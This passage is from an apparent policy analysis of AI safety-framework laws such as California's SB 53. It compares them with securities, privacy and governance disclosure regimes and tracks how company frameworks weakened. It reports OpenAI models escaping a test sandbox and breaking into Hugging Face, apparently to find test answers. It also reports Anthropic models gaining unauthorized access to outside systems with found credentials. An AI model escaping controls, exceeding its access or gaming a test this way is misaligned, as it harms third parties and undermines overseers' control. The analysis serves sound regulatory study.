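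This is the closest thing yet to direct evidence that a framework law leads to vaguer text, but it is a single comparison of documents with different purposes. The newer one summarizes OpenAI's practices for regulators on two continents, so it would probably have been less detailed anyway. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Readers can still find the specific rules there, although OpenAI doesn't present that document as its framework under the law.

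Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. She calls its compliance framework significantly thinner than its voluntary policy because the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She thinks it is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had complied. Anthropic says that much of the framework reflects practices it has used for years. However, Zhu found that when Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed promises about security audits from that policy but kept them in the compliance framework, where the state can enforce them.

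SB 53 still partly covers a voluntary policy that a developer keeps separate from its legal framework. A developer that said it was following its voluntary policy when it wasn't could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the good-faith exception would apply to that statement, and it doesn't apply when a company breaks its legal framework. A developer can therefore put detailed promises in the voluntary policy with less legal risk than in the framework.

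### The Hugging Face attack and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the internet, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

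KQED reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. The law requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", and defines four kinds. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, far more than the attack caused.

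It is less clear whether the incident was of the fourth kind, in which a model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's explanation that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. Whether the incident qualified would depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely broke through its controls, and on how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report.

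Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret, because the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage the risk that models they use internally will circumvent oversight. SB 53 therefore required OpenAI to publish its approach to this kind of event but probably not to disclose the event.

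OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would govern conduct, so a company couldn't satisfy them by describing its approach. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra cost could shield large developers from smaller competitors, but said the protections might still be necessary.

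### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

The introduction alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give the Attorney General detailed information about these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

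The suit matters to drafters because general laws against misleading the public can cover any safety assurance, whether it appears in a framework, a blog post or an interview. SB 53 expressly adds its duties to those under other laws and preserves existing remedies. A developer that writes a cautious legal framework but promises much more elsewhere can still be sued over those promises. If the state wins its claims about misleading assurances, lawyers may start to edit developers' other safety statements too, probably starting with the detailed voluntary policies.

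### Frameworks before and after the laws

Frameworks were already vague before anyone could be fined for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had earlier made a blunter criticism in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

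These papers provide a baseline but can't show what the laws changed. The best source on that is Zhu's study, which collected every public version it could find of the twelve companies' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. It traced 710 individual commitments and recorded whether each was strengthened, weakened, removed or left unchanged. A change counted only if it affected something substantive, such as who must act, what triggers the duty or whether the company "will" or "may" act.

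Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these additions as changes lowers the share to about 48 percent.

In revisions completed before January 1, 2026, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent in later revisions. With six pairs of versions in each period, this difference is too small to mean much, and the later revisions vary widely. In Anthropic's February 2026 revision, 56 of 60 changes weakened existing commitments, compared with only 6 of 16 in Google DeepMind's 2026 revision. Meta's revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones.

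A commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer, and the study doesn't score specificity separately, but it does quote some clear losses of specificity. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compares progress only with "historical rates", although the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The same revision replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and changed a promise that safety cases "will be updated" to one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds.

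DeepMind made all of these changes before SB 53 took effect. It may have been preparing for regulation, but the timing fits other explanations just as well. As mentioned earlier, Karnofsky gave reasons other than the law for Anthropic's 2026 revision. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted by Gallagher. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about such constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but raised the concern that others would use the revision as an excuse.

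Zhu also checked whether companies told readers about the changes. In the eight revisions that came with a description of what had changed, the description failed to identify 64 percent of the changes clearly and didn't mention 30 percent even in general terms. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The overall share was 60 percent before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent afterwards, so the duty to justify modifications doesn't seem to have helped readers find them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for the large one in February 2026.

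The evidence that the laws changed how specifically companies write is therefore thin. Claude models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, including for Anthropic's own policy, and only Zhu checked it by hand. More importantly, the study tracks the companies' main safety policies, which Anthropic and OpenAI no longer present as their SB 53 frameworks. The later group includes no OpenAI revisions. To learn how legal risk affects the text, researchers would need to compare several versions of the compliance documents, but Anthropic has already removed the first three versions of its own from the site where it published them. The EU's AI Office could make this comparison, which outsiders can't, because it should have every update from its signatories.

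## Which features of the older regimes recur in framework laws

Several works on AI disclosure already draw on these precedents. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses climate reporting as its model. It argues that the disclosures companies published after 2017 gave regulators shared knowledge to act on, and that AI disclosure is at an early stage of the same process. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) fits AI risks, such as biased lending models, into categories that companies already report to the SEC. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) suggests that the FTC could use its powers against AI products that don't work, which is close to the privacy analogy.

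How well any of these precedents fits depends on the details of the law, and the regimes differ in most of them:

| Feature | US securities law | FTC and privacy policies | GDPR notices | UK governance code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | False statement, misleading omission, missing content | Broken promise or other deception | Missing or unclear content | Unexplained departure from the code | Broken promise, missing subject, false statement |
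| Who can act | Investors and the SEC | The FTC, and states under their own laws | Regulators and individuals | The FCA, or the company against a director | The Attorney General |
| Penalty | Investors' losses, sometimes billions of dollars | Often nothing for a first case | Up to €20 million or 4% of revenue | Rarely any | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Listed content | Material risks, which the company selects | None under the general federal rule | Detailed list | Detailed code | Ten subjects |
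| Company writes its own standard | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Good faith as a defence | In most fraud suits, but not for a company's offering documents | No | Can reduce a fine | Largely, for directors | For statements, not for broken promises |
| Check against practice | Auditors, for the accounts | Rare | Occasional investigations | Little beyond reading the reports | None required |
| Publishers | Thousands | Most commercial websites | Millions | Hundreds | About a dozen at most |
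| Main readers | Investors and analysts | Few customers, some officials | Few users, regulators | Shareholders and their advisers | Researchers, watchdogs, officials |

### The duty to follow one's own framework

This duty works most like the FTC's rule on broken promises, because the company chooses its promises and then answers for breaking them. Judging by the privacy record, developers will promise less or attach more conditions. The direction of this effect is fairly certain, because being held to promises gives companies a reason to limit them. Its size is unknown, because nobody has separated the effect of FTC enforcement on privacy policies from the effect of companies doing more with data.

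Most American websites could once choose not to publish a privacy policy, but SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework. However, the law sets no minimum standard. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a developer could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Privacy law does more than SB 53 to stop companies from dropping old promises, since a website that applies weaker terms to data it already holds may face an unfairness charge.

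*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments, AI companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results, with no forum in which they must justify their decisions. SB 53 provides a forum by letting the Attorney General take a developer to court, but the developer still writes the standard it must meet.

British companies report against a governance code set by others, so shareholders can see when a company departs from it, whereas a developer that sets itself a low standard has no departure to explain. New York's bill was closer to an outside standard before the governor's amendments. According to ARI, it required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The British finding that companies write boilerplate even when they have little to fear from a court clearly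 applies to AI developers, who did so before the new laws.

Securities law is a weaker precedent because investors can bring class actions and risk factors mostly warn about events outside the company's control. Adding a warning takes almost no effort and may help the company in court. A framework commitment creates work and another way to break the law, so the growth of risk sections doesn't imply that frameworks will fill up with unnecessary promises.

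### Subjects, penalties and checks

AI developers will probably cover all ten listed subjects, some of them thinly. This prediction is the best supported, because German firms added the items that the GDPR required without making their policies more readable, and companies in New Zealand covered more of the required climate subjects. In its findings, the California Legislature called for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but for each subject it only required developers to describe an approach.

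The penalty is small for companies this large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the company took in enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. The GDPR's ceiling of 4 percent, applied to that quarter alone, would be $672 million. Predictions that rely on the size of shareholder suits are therefore weak.

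Lawyers may worry more about other uses of the text. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when developers publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. Someone injured by a model could then cite the framework in a negligence suit, where damages might far exceed $1 million. The paper also argues that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers, so it doesn't recommend writing less.

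SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not broken promises. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* notes that the FTC doesn't have to show that a company intended to deceive, so its rule is similarly strict. Companies drafting frameworks therefore have a reason to replace "we will test every model" with "our current practice is to test every model". That they will do so is a prediction from reading the statute, with no measured record to support it. Extending the exception to broken promises probably wouldn't make frameworks specific, since British companies' disclosures weren't specific when their directors had a similar defence.

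SB 53 also lacks any routine check that developers follow their frameworks. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, but they write the summaries themselves. Climate and banking disclosures seem to improve when they contain numbers that outsiders can check. It is only moderately certain that the same will hold for AI frameworks, because developers often haven't agreed on what to measure.

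### How a lawyer might redraft a commitment

Suppose a developer's engineers want to publish this:

> Before every release, we run our 200-task hacking test. If a model completes 100 tasks or more, we will move it to isolated computers within 24 hours.

A lawyer worried about a *false statement* would notice the word "every", because one skipped test would make the first sentence untrue. She might replace both sentences with an opinion:

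> We believe our testing program provides a reasonable basis for assessing hacking capabilities.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements wouldn't block this if the belief was honest and reasonable. A rule requiring the developer to publish each model's score and the date of the test would block it, because neither is an opinion. SB 53 partly does this by requiring reports on new models to summarize the results of risk assessments.

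If she feared a *misleading omission*, she would keep the original and add a warning:

> Tests may underestimate a model's abilities, and isolation could take longer than expected.

Under the reasoning of the Peloton and Funko rulings, this statement would be misleading if isolating an earlier model had already taken three days. SB 53's ban could also prohibit it, since a developer that knew about the delay would struggle to show good faith. The developer would have to disclose the delay, which would give readers useful information.

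The risk of a *broken promise* leads to a more familiar edit:

> If a model shows significant hacking capabilities, we will take appropriate measures in a timely manner.

Under the European guidelines, privacy notices should use "concrete and definitive" wording, and a similar duty for frameworks would block this sentence. The lawyer could still raise the threshold to 190 tasks and extend the deadline to 30 days, which would be just as precise as the original and much easier to obey. SB 53 allows both versions. To block the second, a law would have to take the threshold and deadline from an outside standard, or require the developer to explain why its own were stricter or looser than that standard.

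If she were concerned only with *missing content*, she could turn the statute's list into a sentence:

> We define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess our models against them and apply mitigations based on the results.

British companies do much the same when they repeat the governance code without saying how they apply it. A form like the one for American banks would prevent this redraft if it had boxes for the test's name, the score, the response and the number of hours allowed. The European rule for prospectuses suggests another method: having an official refuse generic text before the company can publish it.

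The lawyer could also leave the engineers' version in place until a model completes its hundredth task, then delete it that day. The developer would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the old version in force for any model the developer had already begun to test.

### Reasons the precedents might not apply

Only about a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Journalists and officials can read them all, so a developer can't hide a weak commitment among thousands of similar documents. But companies in small groups copy one another too, as xAI seems to have done with a passage in Anthropic's privacy policy. One AI company's decision to weaken its safety standards may also matter more in a small group. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that other companies then have a market incentive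 to follow.

Frameworks also have unusually expert readers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 75 percent for reporting its risks publicly, citing its promise to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, but noted that the company could say more about how it chose which risks to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to the charge of "transparency washing", meaning the pursuit of transparency without any substantive change, by saying that it expects governments, journalists, civil society groups and researchers to use public disclosures to hold companies accountable.

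However, experts can most easily spot a company departing from its framework when the framework is precise, as the disputes over OpenAI's and xAI's models showed. A company that writes precisely can therefore be accused of breaking the law, when a vague framework might have earned it a low grade in a research paper. Expert readers help most when the law also requires precision.

Outside evaluators could make a bigger difference, because they can compare the text with what happens inside the company. Few companies with a privacy policy ever had such evaluators. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, has a section on how outsiders review the company's risk reports and what access they get. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access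 similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

The main weakness of this argument is that these arrangements are voluntary. SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company accepts embedded evaluators now but will carry out the rest of its plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry joins.

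SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. Congress went further in securities law in 2010 by creating a program that pays informants a share of the penalties, but companies still write generic risk factors. Employees also have less to report if the framework contains no clear promise. The California Legislature partly solved this by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public, whatever the framework promises.

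The last difference is that frameworks govern what a developer does instead of only warning of risks, as risk factors do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. It reports that in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution because a model had set off an early warning or because they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Engineers need specific instructions to do this, which gives developers a practical reason to be precise that companies don't have when they list their business risks.

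This is a good objection to the securities analogy, but not to the others. Privacy policies and climate targets also concern conduct, and companies wrote many of them vaguely. A developer can also keep the precise instructions in an internal manual or a separate voluntary policy.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic now writes both securities disclosures and AI safety frameworks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26 to register an initial public offering. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, about a third of the filing. The risk factors ran to 50,400 words in the offering by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 in Meta's.

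The section describes some past events specifically. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and saw personal data about one individual. According to Anthropic, nothing it found suggested that the models had any aim other than completing the tests they had been given. After the Peloton and Funko rulings, a lawyer would have good reason to include such incidents.

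The warnings about the future are broader. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another about models that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". These would cover almost any disaster. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate but says some parts still matter.

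The 1995 safe harbor can't explain the length of this section. The statute's text on govinfo excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering", so the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus couldn't qualify for that protection. They may still help under the bespeaks caution doctrine, an older rule that judges developed. As *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* explains, judges treated a misleading forecast as immaterial if it came with meaningful warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) calls the doctrine an important defence where the safe harbor isn't available.

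Investors who buy shares in an offering can also sue the company over a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving intent. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to write at length. The exclusion seems to affect forecasts more than warnings. The law professor Amanda Rose told the SEC that it stops nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in initial offerings, which she thinks harms investors.

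An error in a prospectus can have much larger consequences than one in a disclosure required by SB 53. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) puts the base offering at about $81 billion. If the prospectus misled investors about safety testing, they could seek compensation for losses on those shares, and that compensation could far exceed SB 53's maximum fine. California already requires something like the second prospectus that Chakravorti wants, but members of the public can't sue under SB 53 over errors in it.

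Anthropic's lawyers also have to keep the prospectus and the framework consistent. The prospectus warns that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", according to Nolan. That admission may protect Anthropic from investors, but it would be awkward beside a framework that expressed full confidence in its tests. Consistency could make the framework more candid about the limits of testing, or bring the prospectus's cautious wording into it.

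Anthropic's later annual reports can qualify for the safe harbor, so researchers will be able to see whether the company starts to publish forecasts and how its warnings change. The SEC's May 2026 proposal could spoil this comparison by letting companies omit risk factors during their first five years of reporting. Researchers could also compare the descriptions of the same risk, such as model theft, in the prospectus and the compliance framework. The company and the facts would be the same, so differences in specificity would have to come from each document's purpose, readers or legal exposure.
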